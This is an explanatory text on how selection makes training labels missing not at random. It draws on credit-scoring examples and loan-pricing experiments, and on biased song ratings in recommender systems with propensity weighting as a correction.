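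Suppose a car lender charges a low rate but requires a large deposit. It approves 1,000 people with identical files, 800 of whom would repay. Applicants whose savings are about to run out may prefer a rival that charges more but asks for almost nothing up front. If 80% of the good applicants and 40% of the bad ones accept the lender's offer, it books 640 good loans and 80 bad ones. It sees 89% of its loans repaid, although only 80% of the people it approved would repay. If it then drops the deposit requirement to attract more customers, and everyone it approves accepts, its default rate will rise from 11% to 20% even though the applicants' files haven't changed.

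When applicants shop around, a lender's score can be too high or too low, depending on which applicants prefer its loan to the alternatives.

### Why good applicants get more offers

Rivals' offers can do harm when they go to good and bad applicants in a cell at different rates. They usually do, because lenders learn different things about the same person.

Broecker (1990), in *Credit-Worthiness Tests and Interbank Competition*, models banks that each run an imperfect, independent test of whether an applicant can repay. More banks mean more chances to pass at least one test, so more people get credit and their average creditworthiness falls. For example, if each test passes 80% of good applicants and 40% of bad ones, a single bank would pass 720 of the 1,000 people in the cell, and 89% of those 720 would repay. With five banks, about 984 would pass at least one test, and 81% of them would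 repay.

This leads to the winner's curse, a term from auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value. A lender may win a borrower because better-informed lenders rejected the application.

The numbers for group a can arise as follows. The first lender sees only the file, but a rival also sees the applicants' bank transactions. The rival makes offers to 500 of the 800 good applicants and 25 of the 200 bad ones, and four in five of each accept. So 400 good applicants and 20 bad ones leave, as in the first table. The 580 who remain include 475 the rival refused, of whom 63% repay. The first lender's labels therefore depend on bank transactions it never saw.

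The winner's curse depends on lenders using different information. If the rival had used the same file, it would have given everyone in the cell the same answer. Shaffer's *The Winner's Curse in Banking* presents the first empirical evidence of the effect in banking and suggests that common filters, such as commercial credit scores, reduce it. A shared score is part of X, so refusals that depend on it do not violate MAR.

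Petriconi's *Bank Competition, Information Choice and Inefficient Lending Booms* models borrowers who use a loan offer from a bank that has screened them to bargain for better terms elsewhere. Banks in the model foresee this and screen less, which makes credit too loose in good times and too scarce in recessions. If this happens in practice, the information behind rivals' offers may change over the business cycle, and so may the selection ratio.

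Applicants have private information too. Phillips and Raffard give the example of a borrower who has had a series of bad job reviews and is eager to get a loan before losing the job. This borrower will accept a higher price and is more likely to default than others with the same file. They also suggest that borrowers who are worse at planning their finances may accept higher rates and default more often, even if they know nothing the lender doesn't.

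This effect is weaker when borrowers overlook some of their offers. In *Regulatory Interventions in Consumer Financial Markets*, Galenianos and Gavazza (2022) study the US credit card market before the 2008 financial crisis, when the average consumer received several preapproved offers a month at very different interest rates. Their calibrated model implies that most borrowers examined few of these offers. If only two in five people with the rival's offer had accepted it, 200 good applicants and 10 bad ones would have left, and the first lender would have seen 76% repaid instead of 69%. This calculation assumes that noticing offers is unrelated to repayment. If people who compare offers carefully are also more likely to repay, the applicants who leave will be better risks even when good and bad applicants receive the same offers.

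### Borrowers who refinance

Borrowers can also leave after accepting the loan. After a year of punctual payments, a borrower may refinance, which means taking a cheaper loan from another lender and using it to pay off the old one. The original lender never sees whether the borrower would have defaulted later.

Of the 580 borrowers in group a, 400 would repay if they kept the loan to the end. Suppose a quarter of those refinance, along with a tenth of the 180 who would default. If the lender drops the refinanced loans from its data, it is left with 300 good loans and 162 bad ones, and the repayment rate falls from 69% to 65%. The ratio of the share of repayers who stay to the share of defaulters who stay is 0.75/0.9, or 0.83. Multiplying this by the ratio of 0.56 for accepting the loan gives an overall selection ratio of 0.46.

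The lender could instead record a refinanced loan as repaid, which is literally true. It would then count 418 of 580 loans as good, or 72%. No labels would be missing, but 18 of the loans counted as good went to people who would have defaulted if no rival had taken over the debt. If rivals stop refinancing such loans in a credit squeeze, the original lender will bear those defaults.

A lender can also use the data from each loan for the months it was open, as medical researchers do with patients who leave a study early. This avoids discarding data, but it requires MAR again at the last step, meaning that people who refinance would have defaulted later at the same rate as people with the same record who stayed.

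The length of the observation period also matters. The Australian bank's five-month window leaves little time for refinancing but misses every later default. *Hidden Tails* keeps LendingClub loans issued in 2012 that had ended in default or full repayment, and drops those with no final outcome. The records run to 2018, so nearly all of the 2012 loans had time to finish, and dropping the rest should do little harm. The same rule applied to loans issued in 2017 would keep those that were repaid or defaulted early and drop the many still being repaid on schedule.

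### A score for future takers

A lender could reply that it makes or loses money only on the approved applicants who take its loan, so it does not need to know how all 1,000 would repay. Of those who take the loan, 69% repay, and the same share will repay next year if applicants have the same offers and make the same choices.

The reply is correct. If the target population is future takers, T = 1 marks the people who will accept. T has the same selection ratio as Z, 0.56, so the labelled and target odds are equal.

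Using the 80% score to set interest rates can lose the lender money. Suppose each loan is for $1,000 over one year, the lender has no funding costs, and when a borrower defaults, the lender receives no interest and loses half of the principal. A lender that expected 80% of borrowers to repay would break even at an interest rate of 12.5%. At that rate, the 580 loans it books would earn 400 × $125 = $50,000 in interest and lose 180 × $500 = $90,000. It would need a rate of 22.5% to break even on those loans.

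The right target population depends on how the lender uses the score. Future applicants who will accept the lender's offer are the right population for pricing today's product or setting aside money against losses. A comparison of creditworthiness between groups of applicants should cover everyone who applied, and the score learned from booked loans is wrong for that purpose.

Applying the score to everyone also gives wrong predictions if customers can no longer choose another lender. Suppose the bank automatically gives every approved customer a credit line, or merges with the rival and keeps the customers who used to leave. The pool now includes people who would have gone elsewhere, so 80% repay, but the score predicts 69%. If the bank sells its score to a lender whose applicants have no other offers, that lender will turn away people it should have accepted.

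### New competitors and new prices

Even for future takers, the score is right only while the alternatives stay the same. If a second rival enters with an independent test like the first one's and also takes half of the remaining good applicants and a tenth of the remaining bad ones, the lender keeps 200 good borrowers and 162 bad ones. Only 55% will repay, even though the applicants' files and the lender's rules have not changed. *Fintech Lending and Credit Market Competition* describes how traditional banks could be left with riskier customers if fintech lenders screen well enough to poach the good ones. If the existing rival closed instead, repayment would rise to 80% and the lender's score would be too low.

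Competition can also change how carefully lenders screen. *Competition and Selection in Credit Markets* (Yannelis and Zhang, 2021) presents a model in which screening has a large fixed cost, so lenders with small market shares have less reason to pay for it. In this model, more competition leaves all lenders with a riskier pool and can raise interest rates. Yannelis and Zhang find support for this in US car loans.

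A change in the lender's own price has a similar effect. In Oliver and Thaker's illustration, raising the rate from 6% to 7% cuts the number of takers from 300 to 200 and raises the share who default from 17% to 20%. If the odds of repayment among everyone who received an offer were 10 to 1 at both prices, acceptance fell from 18.3% to 11.7% among good applicants and from 36.7% to 29.3% among bad ones. Acceptance fell by a larger proportion among good applicants, so the selection ratio fell from 0.5 to 0.4.

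Phillips and Raffard prove that this is the general condition. Default among takers rises with the price exactly when good applicants are more price-sensitive than bad ones. For an applicant segment with default rate D, the rate of increase is

dD/dp = z × D × (1 − D),

where p is the price and z is the difference between good and bad applicants in the proportion who drop out for each small increase in price. If z is constant, the log odds of default rise in a straight line with the price. The increase is steepest when D is one half, so a price rise does more damage among risky borrowers than among safe ones.

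A lender that raises its interest rate to cover defaults can therefore cause more of them. Suppose the lender above charges 12.5%, and each extra percentage point raises the odds of default among those who accept by 5%. At 12.5%, 31% default and the lender needs to charge 22.5% to break even. At 22.5%, about 42% default and it needs 37%. At 37%, about 60% default and it needs over 70%. With these numbers the lender can't break even at any interest rate, although it would make money at 12.6% if everyone it approved accepted. Phillips and Raffard offer this as an explanation of why lenders refuse some borrowers instead of charging them more.

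A loan's price can also affect whether the borrower repays. A larger monthly payment leaves less money to cover a medical bill or a spell without work, so a borrower who would repay at 8% interest may default at 20%. Phillips and Raffard call this the capacity effect and distinguish it from adverse selection. A lender cannot separate the two just by observing that defaults rise after a price increase. That takes experiments in which lenders vary prices at random.

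### Recording the other offers

The problem arises because the file lacks some information, so one remedy is to add it. Suppose the lender learns, for each approved applicant in group a, whether the rival has made an offer.

| | Approved | Take this lender's loan | Takers who repay | Approved applicants who would repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival made an offer | 525 | 105 | 100 (95%) | 500 (95%) |
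| Rival made no offer | 475 | 475 | 300 (63%) | 300 (63%) |

Four in five applicants with the rival's offer leave, whether or not they would repay, and nobody without an offer leaves. The selection ratio is therefore 1 in both rows, and within each row the share of takers who repay equals the share of approved applicants who would. The labels are MAR once X includes the offer.

The lender can then score the two kinds of applicant separately. If it won't know about rival offers when it scores new applicants, it can still use that information in training by counting each taker with a rival offer five times and each taker without one once. That gives 800 good cases and 200 bad ones, and so the correct score of 80% for the file alone.

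This works only because some people with the rival's offer took the first lender's loan anyway. If everyone with that offer had accepted it, the labels would still be MAR given the offer, but the top row would have no labels and overlap would fail. The inattentive borrowers whom Galenianos and Gavazza describe supply the labels in that row.

There could still be problems within the rows, because the terms of an offer matter as well as its existence. People with generous offers may be both safer and more likely to leave. A record of offers also doesn't show which borrowers fear for their jobs. Bockel-Rickermann and colleagues, who use data from a Belgian bank to study how customers respond to loan prices, assume that X contains everything relevant to the customer's decision, including competitors' offers. They acknowledge that this assumption is easily violated, and that the industry calls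 not knowing those offers "competitive uncertainty".

Lenders could ask applicants whether they have another offer, but every applicant would have a reason to say yes, because those who do would look safer (95% against 63%). Credit register records are harder to fake. Eccles and Siciliani (2022), in *Should lenders be able to observe who recently accessed a credit report?*, consider whether registers should record loan requests that a lender rejected. They point out that a failed or withdrawn application elsewhere can be informative, particularly if the other lender is better at screening. But if the register shows only that someone applied, the lender still has to guess which side turned the other down.

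Many applicants who decline a lender's offer take out a similar loan elsewhere, so a credit bureau can sometimes supply a substitute for their missing outcomes. Oliver and Thaker mention research by Agarwal and co-authors that used proprietary data to estimate the risk of people who declined one lender's offer and accepted another's. Rambachan and colleagues list default on other credit products among the substitutes researchers use for missing outcomes. The substitute is imperfect because the rival's loan was probably cheaper and therefore easier to repay. People who declined the offer and didn't borrow elsewhere still have no outcome.

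## Experiments that randomised loan offers

A lender can test whether its applicants' private information matters by varying its offer at random and comparing the default rates of those who accept. If it does, a worse offer should bring in borrowers who default more often than their files predict.

### Why one interest rate is not enough

Ordinary loan records cannot show whether high interest rates put off safer applicants, because lenders may have had a reason for the rate they gave each borrower. Setting rates at random removes that possibility, but it does not separate this selection effect from what economists usually call moral hazard, in which a high rate makes the same people less able or less willing to repay.

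Only selection makes the labels missing not at random. If the only effect of a 30% interest rate is to make everyone more likely to default, repayment among the people who borrowed at 30% still accurately reflects how all the approved applicants would have repaid at that rate.

Karlan and Zinman (2009), in *Observing Unobservables*, separated the two effects by changing the interest rate after people had accepted it. They worked with one of the largest micro-lenders in South Africa, which made unsecured loans to the working poor, typically for four months at about 200% a year. In 2003 the lender mailed offers to 57,533 former clients with good repayment records. It had already sorted these clients into low, medium and high risk, and it randomised the offers within each category.

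Each letter quoted an offer rate, which ranged from 3.25% a month up to the client's usual rate, itself between 7.75% and 11.75%. Interested clients applied at a branch, where a loan officer decided on approval, maximum size and length as if the client were paying the usual rate. Software revealed the contract rate only after these decisions, and for 41% of clients it was lower than the rate in the letter. After the borrower completed the paperwork, the branch manager told 47% of clients that they would keep the contract rate on any further loans for a year if they repaid on time.

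Some invented default rates show how the comparisons work. No group has a low offer rate and a high contract rate, because the lender never raised the rate after making an offer.

| Rate in the letter | Rate in the contract | Default |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | 20% |
| High | Low | 17% |
| Low | Low | 14% |

The borrowers in the bottom two rows repay on identical terms, but one group accepted a high rate and the other a low one, so the 3-point gap between them comes from selection. The borrowers in the top two rows all accepted the high rate, so the 3-point gap between them comes from the terms. An experiment that randomised a single rate would have only the first and last rows, and could not show how much of the 6-point gap between them comes from selection and how much from the terms.

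The design works only if the lower rate came as a surprise. Karlan and Zinman checked this and found that neither clients' decisions to apply nor officers' decisions to approve were correlated with the rates revealed later. Of the 5,028 clients who applied, 4,348 got loans. No approved applicant turned a loan down, so in this experiment clients selected themselves when they decided whether to answer the letter.

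### The South African estimates

Karlan and Zinman measured default in three ways. The table gives the estimated effects in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

| Measure of default | Average | Offer rate 1 point higher | Contract rate 1 point higher | Promise of a low rate on future loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of debt past due | 9% | +0.5 (0.3) | +0.5 (0.3) | −1.9 (1.0) |
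| Share of months in arrears | 22% | +0.2 (0.3) | +0.6 (0.3) | −2.8 (1.1) |
| Account in collection | 12% | +0.7 (0.5) | +0.1 (0.5) | −2.5 (1.2) |

In the clearest result, shown in the last column, clients whom the lender promised a low future rate defaulted 13% to 21% less than average. The promise did not change the cost of the current loan, so it must have changed how hard people tried to repay, or whether they chose to.

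The effect of the offer rate, which captures selection, is positive on every measure but never statistically significant, and Karlan and Zinman describe the evidence for selection as weak. *Identifying Information Asymmetries in a Consumer Credit Market in South Africa*, a summary by Innovations for Poverty Action, which ran the experiment, reports that the offer rate had no effect on default, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a substantial effect.

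Karlan and Zinman also point out that the offer rate could attract two kinds of worse borrower, people with riskier prospects and people who already expect to make less effort to repay. They cannot tell the two apart. The distinction would matter to an economist designing a contract, but not to a lender training a score, because both kinds repay at a different rate from other people with the same file.

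The experiment could also overstate the MAR violation. The estimates control only for the lender's three risk categories, the branch and the date of the letter, and the lender knew much more than that. In a working paper also titled *Observing Unobservables*, Karlan and Zinman (2005) found that credit scores and the number of past loans helped predict default even within the lender's categories. If a high offer rate attracted people with low credit scores, a model that used the scores would account for that part of the selection.

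### What changed between the two versions

The main results of the 2005 paper were instead selection among women and an effect of the loan terms mainly among men. It concluded that the two together explained about 20% of default. The published paper reports the results by gender only in an online appendix, and attributes 13% to 21% of default to the effect of the terms alone.

The two figures look alike but measure different things. For the earlier one, Karlan and Zinman compared clients the lender had classed as high-risk with those it had classed as low-risk. High-risk women spent 17 percentage points more of their months in arrears than low-risk women. The estimates implied that a monthly rate 4 points lower would reduce women's arrears by 3.2 points through selection, which is about a fifth of the gap between the classes, not a fifth of all default. The later figure is the effect of the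 promised future rate as a share of average default. In the working paper, that effect was only 7% to 16%.

The difference between men and women would matter for fairness if it were real. Women who accepted a high offer rate would be riskier than other women with the same file, while the men who accepted would be typical. The lender's score would then be too low for women, as in the earlier example of two equally creditworthy groups whose good applicants left at different rates. But Karlan and Zinman had expected women to show less selection than men, if anything, and called the result a puzzle, and their evidence is too weak for a lender to rely on.

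The working paper also found that selection weakened as clients took more loans. The estimate was 43% smaller for a client with the average 4.3 past loans than for one with none. The lender may learn about clients by lending to them, or frequent borrowers may be a different sort of client. Either way, selection could be stronger among people new to the lender, but the lender could not test this because too few of them responded. It mailed randomised offers to 3,000 people from a purchased list, and one borrowed. A second mailing of 5,000 letters, without randomised rates, brought two responses.

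### From an estimate to a selection ratio

The experiment does not reveal the selection ratio of either offer, but it does show how the ratio changes from one offer to the other. Borrowers' odds of repayment are the population odds times the selection ratio, and the population odds are the same for both offers because the lender chose at random who got which letter. For borrowers who end up with the same contract, dividing one equation by the other gives

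odds among those who accepted the high offer / odds among those who accepted the low offer = selection ratio of the high offer / selection ratio of the low offer.

If everyone who would accept the high rate would also accept the low one, this relative ratio compares good and bad borrowers among the people who would accept the low rate. It is the chance that a good borrower would also accept the high rate, divided by the chance that a bad borrower would.

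Of the three South African measures, only the share of accounts in collection is a proportion of people, so only it fits the formula. The lender's usual monthly rates for low-risk and high-risk clients differ by 4 points. The estimate implies that a monthly rate higher by that much would raise the share of accounts in collection by 4 × 0.7 = 2.8 points, from 12% to 14.8%. The odds of staying out of collection would fall from 7.3 to 5.8, a relative ratio of 0.79.

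The 95% confidence interval for that figure is about 0.6 to 1.1. The lower end is close to the 0.56 in the invented example of applicants who accept another lender's offer, where the learned score was 11 points too low. The upper end would mean that higher rates attract slightly safer people. A lender could not tell from this result whether its labels were close enough to MAR.

### Credit card mailings

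American card issuers have run much larger mailings. The Kellogg School of Management's *Credit Solicitations as Market Experiments in the U.S. Credit Card Industry*, a teaching case based on research by Larry Ausubel, describes an issuer that sent hundreds of thousands of offers in a typical experiment. People who responded to offers with higher interest rates had worse credit records than those who responded to lower ones, and were more likely to become delinquent or go bankrupt over the next 27 months.

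Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and Liu (2010), in *The Importance of Adverse Selection in the Credit Card Market*, studied several large randomised trials of preapproved card offers by another financial institution. They too found that people who accepted the inferior offers had poorer credit quality on record. That finding is compatible with MAR, because a model can use the credit record. But these people were also significantly more likely to default after the researchers controlled for recorded risk, demographic characteristics and later economic shocks.

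This second finding could mean that MAR fails, but the terms could also have caused it, since a worse card costs more to repay. Ausubel argued that the terms could have had only a trivial effect on default over the range of rates in his data, which was 8 percentage points a year. The South African rates covered a far wider range, so they don't test his argument directly. But for the share of debt past due, Karlan and Zinman estimated equal effects for the offer rate and the contract rate, so it is risky to assume that one of them is negligible.

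### When a longer loan becomes available

Hertzberg, Liberman and Paravisini (2016), in *Adverse Selection on Maturity*, held the terms fixed without an experiment. LendingClub offered 36-month loans for any amount from $1,000, but until 2013 it offered 60-month loans only for $16,000 or more. In March 2013 it lowered that minimum to $12,000, and in July to $10,000. The rates on 36-month loans stayed the same throughout.

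So someone who took a $13,000 loan over 36 months in February had no 60-month alternative for that amount, while someone who took the same loan in April had turned one down. Hertzberg and colleagues compared the default rates of people who took such loans before and after each change. To account for other changes over those months, they subtracted the change in default rates for loan amounts that the new policy did not affect. Their sample had 60,514 loans issued between December 2012 and October 2013.

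The number of 36-month loans fell by 14.5% once the longer loan was available, and the default rate among the remaining borrowers was 0.8 percentage points lower than the 9.2% before the change. For 1,000 people who would have taken the short loan if it were the only choice, these figures imply the following.

| | People | Would default on the short loan | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, when only the short loan is available | 1,000 | 92 | 9.2% |
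| Those who still choose the short loan | 855 | 72 | 8.4% |
| Those who switch to the longer loan | 145 | 20 | 14% |

About 86% of the good borrowers keep the short loan, compared with 78% of the bad ones, so the selection ratio is 1.1. The riskier borrowers are more likely to leave, as in the example of the car lender that required a large deposit. A score trained on the remaining short loans would be slightly too high for the full group of 1,000 borrowers.

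The result is good evidence against MAR because LendingClub publishes all the information that investors see about a borrower. When Hertzberg and colleagues added every recorded variable to their model, the estimate hardly changed, so the borrower's choice of loan helped predict repayment even after accounting for those variables.

The effect on the score is less than one percentage point, mostly because few people switched. The switchers were about 1.65 times as likely to default as people with the same recorded facts who stayed. Rambachan and colleagues tried a limit of 1.5 on this kind of multiple for the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. LendingClub's switchers differ from applicants refused by an Australian bank, but they show that 1.5 is not an especially cautious limit.

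Selection did not significantly affect default in the first 12 months, although more than a third of defaults happened in that time. Hertzberg and colleagues conclude that the switchers privately expected later shocks to their finances, such as losing a job. A lender that measured default after a year, or after five months like the Australian bank, could have found no selection and wrongly concluded that its labels were MAR.

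The study was not randomised, so it depends on the assumption that nothing else changed for borrowers of $12,000 to $16,000 in March and of $10,000 to $12,000 in July. A coincidence is less likely because the change happened on two dates, and the researchers found no sign that LendingClub had advertised it or that other lenders had made a similar one.

### A price cut at a Chinese platform

DeFusco, Tang and Yannelis (2021), in *Measuring the Welfare Cost of Asymmetric Information in Consumer Credit Markets*, studied an experiment that a large online lending platform in China ran in early 2018. The platform randomly divided approved applicants for 12-month loans into two groups. One paid the standard price, which was 36% of the amount borrowed on average, and the other paid 21.5%. The analysis covers 10,991 applicants.

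At the standard price, about 58% took the loan, and the platform failed to recover about 13% of promised payments. At the lower price, 65% took the loan and the unrecovered share was about 11%. DeFusco and colleagues acknowledge they can't tell how much of the difference is due to selection, because each applicant saw only one rate.

Their estimates still limit how much of it can be. If we treat the unrecovered share of payments as the share of loans that went bad, the fitted lines give the following numbers per 1,000 approved applicants.

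| | Take the loan | Bad loans | Good loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard price (36%) | 584 | 75 | 509 |
| Lower price (21.5%) | 647 | 74 | 573 |

The lower price attracted 63 more borrowers without adding any bad loans. For selection alone to explain this, all 63 would have to be good borrowers, and that would still not account for the one extra bad loan at the standard price. More likely, the lower price also helped some people repay who would otherwise have defaulted, or chance exaggerated the difference. The standard error on the effect of price on unrecovered payments is nearly half the estimate.

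The table allows the strongest selection if all 63 extra borrowers are good. Then 509 of the 572 good borrowers and all 75 bad ones would still borrow at the standard price, so the relative selection ratio would be 0.89. If the terms explain the whole difference, the ratio is 1.

The result also varied with the platform's own credit rating. A price 10 points higher raised the unrecovered share by 1.2 to 1.3 points among applicants with lower ratings. Among those with the best rating, the estimate was about half as large and not statistically distinguishable from zero. The rating is part of X, so if some of this effect is selection, the selection ratio may be further from 1 in the lower-rated cells, where a lender most needs an accurate score.

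### Repayment under which terms?

As with money bail, the label can depend on the terms. Some of the South African borrowers repaid only because the lender had promised them a cheaper loan next time. A score learned from their records is right for applicants who get the same promise but too high for those who don't.

The score can change the outcome too. Duarte and Fonseca (2026), in *Self-Fulfilling Credit Scores*, used a rule that counts several credit checks within 14 days as one. People whose checks fell just outside that window scored about five points lower, on average, than people whose checks fell just inside it, though their credit reports were otherwise alike. Among people with earlier negative marks on their records, the extra counted check raised default by 3.2 percentage points over two years. It made no difference to people with clean records. Duarte and Fonseca estimate that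 at least 13% of the relationship between scores and default in the first group is self-fulfilling. Even a lender with no missing labels could therefore have a score that partly causes the defaults it predicts.

### The offers nobody recorded

All these studies vary one lender's terms, and none of them records what other lenders offered the same people.

A lender that experiments on price can completely miss the selection that rivals' offers cause. The lender in the earlier example keeps 400 good borrowers and 180 bad ones after a rival's offer, so it sees 31% default when the correct figure is 20%. If it tests a slightly lower price that attracts 10% more good borrowers and 10% more bad ones, it has 440 good and 198 bad, and default is still 31%. The relative selection ratio is exactly 1, which indicates no selection, even though the selection ratio is 0.56 at both prices.

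Hertzberg and colleagues note that if LendingClub's customers could already get a similar 60-month loan elsewhere, those who wanted one would have left before 2013, and the new loans would have made no difference. Their estimate therefore measures only the selection that the new option added beyond what rival lenders had already caused.

Some borrowers will go to another lender if a price is too high. DeFusco and colleagues argue that their experiment avoids this problem because it tested a price cut. On their account, every other lender would charge the same applicant the standard price, so only this platform offered the cheaper loan. That assumption is reasonable for their purpose of estimating demand in the whole market. But it rules out the case that matters most for MAR, in which a rival with better information makes good offers to the safer applicants and refuses the others. Of the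 approved applicants, 42% declined the standard price, and the data do not show how many of them borrowed elsewhere.

Rival lenders may have mattered less in South Africa. The 2005 working paper cites survey evidence that lenders in this market generally did not cut their prices, even for good customers. The South African results are therefore weak evidence about a market like US credit cards before 2008, where rival offers were plentiful.

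Karlan and Zinman's design could measure the full selection ratio if the low offer were attractive enough that almost every approved applicant accepted it. The lender would quote this low rate to a random half of the applicants and its usual rate to the other half. Those who accepted the usual rate would learn only afterwards that they were getting the low one. Both groups would repay on the same terms, but the first would include nearly everyone and the second only those who had not gone to a rival lender. With the numbers above, and if the low rate did not change how anyone repaid, 20% of the first group and 31% of the second would default. The relative ratio would be 0.56, which is the selection ratio of the usual offer.

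No lender in these studies came close to having everyone accept. Even at the lower price, 35% of the Chinese platform's approved applicants declined, and fewer than 9% of the South African clients answered the letter. An offer that nearly everyone accepts would also be expensive, and would show how people repay at a very low rate rather than the usual one.

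## Listeners who choose which songs to rate

Whether a loan produces a label depends on the lender, its rivals and the applicant. When a music service lets people rate songs, the listener alone decides whether to give a label.

The ratings train a recommender system, software that predicts how much each person will like things they haven't tried. Each case is now one listener paired with one song. The label Y is the number of stars, from one to five, that the listener would give the song, and Z = 1 if the listener has rated it. The service has labels for a small share of the pairs and uses the system to predict the rest.

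The labels are MAR only if, among listener-song pairs with the same recorded facts, a song the listener would give five stars is as likely to be rated as one they would give three. This is hard to believe, because if ratings influence what the service plays next, people have a reason to rate songs they love or can't stand and little reason to rate songs they hardly notice.

### What listeners said and what they did

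Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2007), in *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, tested this on LaunchCast, Yahoo's internet radio service, which adapted each person's station to their ratings. In August and September 2006, 35,786 users joined the study by clicking a link in the player. They answered a questionnaire and then rated ten songs drawn at random from a set of 1,000, with a 30-second clip of each. The main analysis covers the 5,400 participants who had already rated at least ten of the 1,000 songs in normal use.

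This gave the researchers two sets of ratings from the same people, one for songs they had chosen to rate and one for songs picked at random. Four- and five-star ratings were many times rarer in the random set. About 1,700 listener-song pairs appeared in both sets, and the two ratings mostly agreed, so people had not simply become harsher during the survey.

About 65% of the participants said that their opinion of a song affects whether they rate it. The table compares what they said about each kind of song with an estimate of what listeners did. To get the estimate for five-star songs, for example, Marlin and colleagues used data from 400 participants and divided the share of all listener-song pairs that already had a five-star rating by the share of random songs that got five stars. The table assumes that "hate" corresponds to one star, "don't like" to two, and so on.

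| Opinion of the song | Say they rate such songs "very often" when they hear them | Estimated chance that such a song has a rating |
|---|---|---|
| Hate (1 star) | 78% | 1.4% |
| Don't like (2 stars) | 64% | 1.1% |
| Neutral (3 stars) | 37% | 2.7% |
| Like (4 stars) | 73% | 6.3% |
| Love (5 stars) | 94% | 22.5% |

Listeners say they are more likely to rate songs they love or hate, but the estimated chance of a rating rises almost steadily with the number of stars. This is probably because people have to hear a song before they can rate it, and LaunchCast users could steer their stations away from music they disliked. As with loans, the chance of a label is the product of the chances at each step, here hearing the song and then rating it. Listeners hear liked songs much more often than hated ones, and this hides their greater tendency to rate the hated songs they do hear.

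The effect on the data is large. Suppose 10,000 listener-song pairs have identical recorded facts, and the true rating is one star for half of them. The true ratings below are invented, but the chances that a listener rates a song are the Yahoo estimates.

| True rating | Pairs | Chance of a rating | Ratings given | Share of all ratings given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 star | 5,000 | 1.4% | 70 | 17% |
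| 2 stars | 2,000 | 1.1% | 22 | 5% |
| 3 stars | 1,000 | 2.7% | 27 | 7% |
| 4 stars | 1,000 | 6.3% | 63 | 15% |
| 5 stars | 1,000 | 22.5% | 225 | 55% |

Songs in this group deserve 2.1 stars on average, but the 407 ratings average 3.9. If a rating of four or five stars counts as the favourable outcome, the selection ratio is 9.7, compared with 0.56 in the example of applicants who accept another lender's offer.

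Marlin and colleagues point out that the gap between the two sets of ratings does not by itself prove that MAR fails. If LaunchCast played more jazz to someone who had praised jazz, that person would hear and rate more songs they liked, but their earlier ratings, which are on record, would account for this. Overall averages can differ under MAR, as they did for the bank whose borrowers repaid more often than its applicants. The questionnaire is more direct evidence against MAR because it asked listeners about deciding to rate songs they had already heard, although people may misreport their habits.

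### Why ordinary testing hides the problem

Marlin and colleagues also compared two models that sort listeners into groups with similar tastes. One assumes MAR, while the other uses the five estimated chances of a rating. They trained the models on about 218,000 ratings that listeners had chosen to give, and tested them on 50,000 ratings of random songs. The first model's predictions were off by 1.21 stars on average, and the second's by 0.71. Allowing the first model more groups improved its fit to the training data but made its predictions for random songs slightly worse.

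A company that tests its model on ratings held back from its own data would miss this problem. In *Collaborative Prediction and Ranking with Non-Random Missing Data* (2009), Marlin and Zemel tested similar models on songs that listeners had chosen to rate and on random songs. The model that assumes MAR predicted best on the chosen songs, but on the random songs it was clearly worse than the models that allow for selection. When listeners choose the test songs too, the bias in the test data matches the bias in the training data, and the two cancel out, as Marlin and Zemel put it in their conference slides.

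The right test depends on what the service wants to predict. A service that wants to predict the next rating someone will choose to give should use chosen ratings, just as a lender pricing loans for future takers can use data on past takers. But a service that wants to suggest unfamiliar songs needs predictions for all the listener-song pairs without ratings. Researchers are still working on how to serve both purposes, and *ConAlign* (2026) proposes a framework for balancing biased and unbiased recommendation.

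### Weighting by the chance of a rating

In *Recommendations as Treatments*, Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) apply the reweighting method from survey statistics to recommender systems. They divide the error on each rated user-item pair by the probability that the pair gets a rating.

They first tried this in a simulation where they knew every rating. They took 100,000 film ratings, filled in the missing ones with a model, and hid 95% of the result in a way that made a four-star rating 64 times as likely to stay visible as a one-star rating. Then they scored two flawed predictors. One mistook some one-star films for five-star films, and the other mistook the same number of four-star films for five-star films, which is a much smaller error.

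| | True average error | Measured on the visible ratings | Measured with weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes 1 star for 5 | 0.102 | 0.011 | 0.102 |
| Mistakes 4 stars for 5 | 0.026 | 0.173 | 0.026 |

Someone relying on the visible ratings would choose the worse predictor, because it is badly wrong only on films that hardly anybody rates.

In that simulation, Schnabel and colleagues set the probability that each pair had a rating. A real service has to estimate these probabilities, and Schnabel and colleagues describe two ways to do so. The first predicts whether a pair has a rating from recorded facts, such as the listener's age or whether the service promoted the item. This method, which a bank also uses to model approval, requires MAR.

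Weighting can't correct for selection on the rating itself. The 10,000 pairs in the earlier example all have the same recorded facts, and 4.07% of them have a rating, so every rating gets the same weight of about 25 and the weighted average is still 3.9 stars. The service couldn't detect the mistake from the 407 ratings, because it would see the same ratings if listeners rated songs regardless of opinion and would give 55% of all songs five stars.

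The second way makes the chance depend on the number of stars. This is possible because only pairs with a rating need a weight, and the service knows how many stars those pairs got. By Bayes' rule, for each number of stars r,

P(Z=1 | Y=r) = P(Y=r | Z=1) × P(Z=1) / P(Y=r).

The service can calculate both terms in the numerator from its ordinary data. In the example, 55.3% of ratings are five stars and 4.07% of pairs have a rating. That data doesn't include the denominator, the share of all songs that deserve five stars, but the service can estimate it from a random sample. If listeners rate songs chosen at random and give 10% of them five stars, the chance that a five-star song gets rated is 0.553 × 0.0407 / 0.10 = 22.5%. Each five-star rating then counts as 4.4 pairs and each one-star rating as 71, which restores the correct average of 2.1.

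The sample can be small because it is only used to estimate five shares. The model still learns who likes what from the chosen ratings. Schnabel and colleagues used 5% of Yahoo's random ratings, about 2,700, to set the weights for more than 300,000 chosen ones. They then trained matrix factorisation, a standard method that describes each listener and each song by a short list of numbers, with and without these weights, and tested both versions on the remaining random ratings. Weighting reduced the mean squared error from 1.891 to 0.989 and the average error from 1.15 stars to 0.81. The best published results for the earlier approach of modelling selection explicitly were 1.115 and 0.77, so weighting was better on squared error and slightly worse on average error.

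In a second experiment, they asked 290 online workers to pick a coat in a simulated shop, then to rate 24 coats they had looked at and 16 random ones. Weights based on recorded facts, such as the shopper's age group and the type of coat, reduced the mean squared error on the random coats by 9%, from 1.202 to 1.093, compared with 48% in the Yahoo data. The two experiments differ in too many ways to attribute the whole difference to the weights. For instance, the shoppers may have been less selective than the radio listeners, which would leave less to correct.

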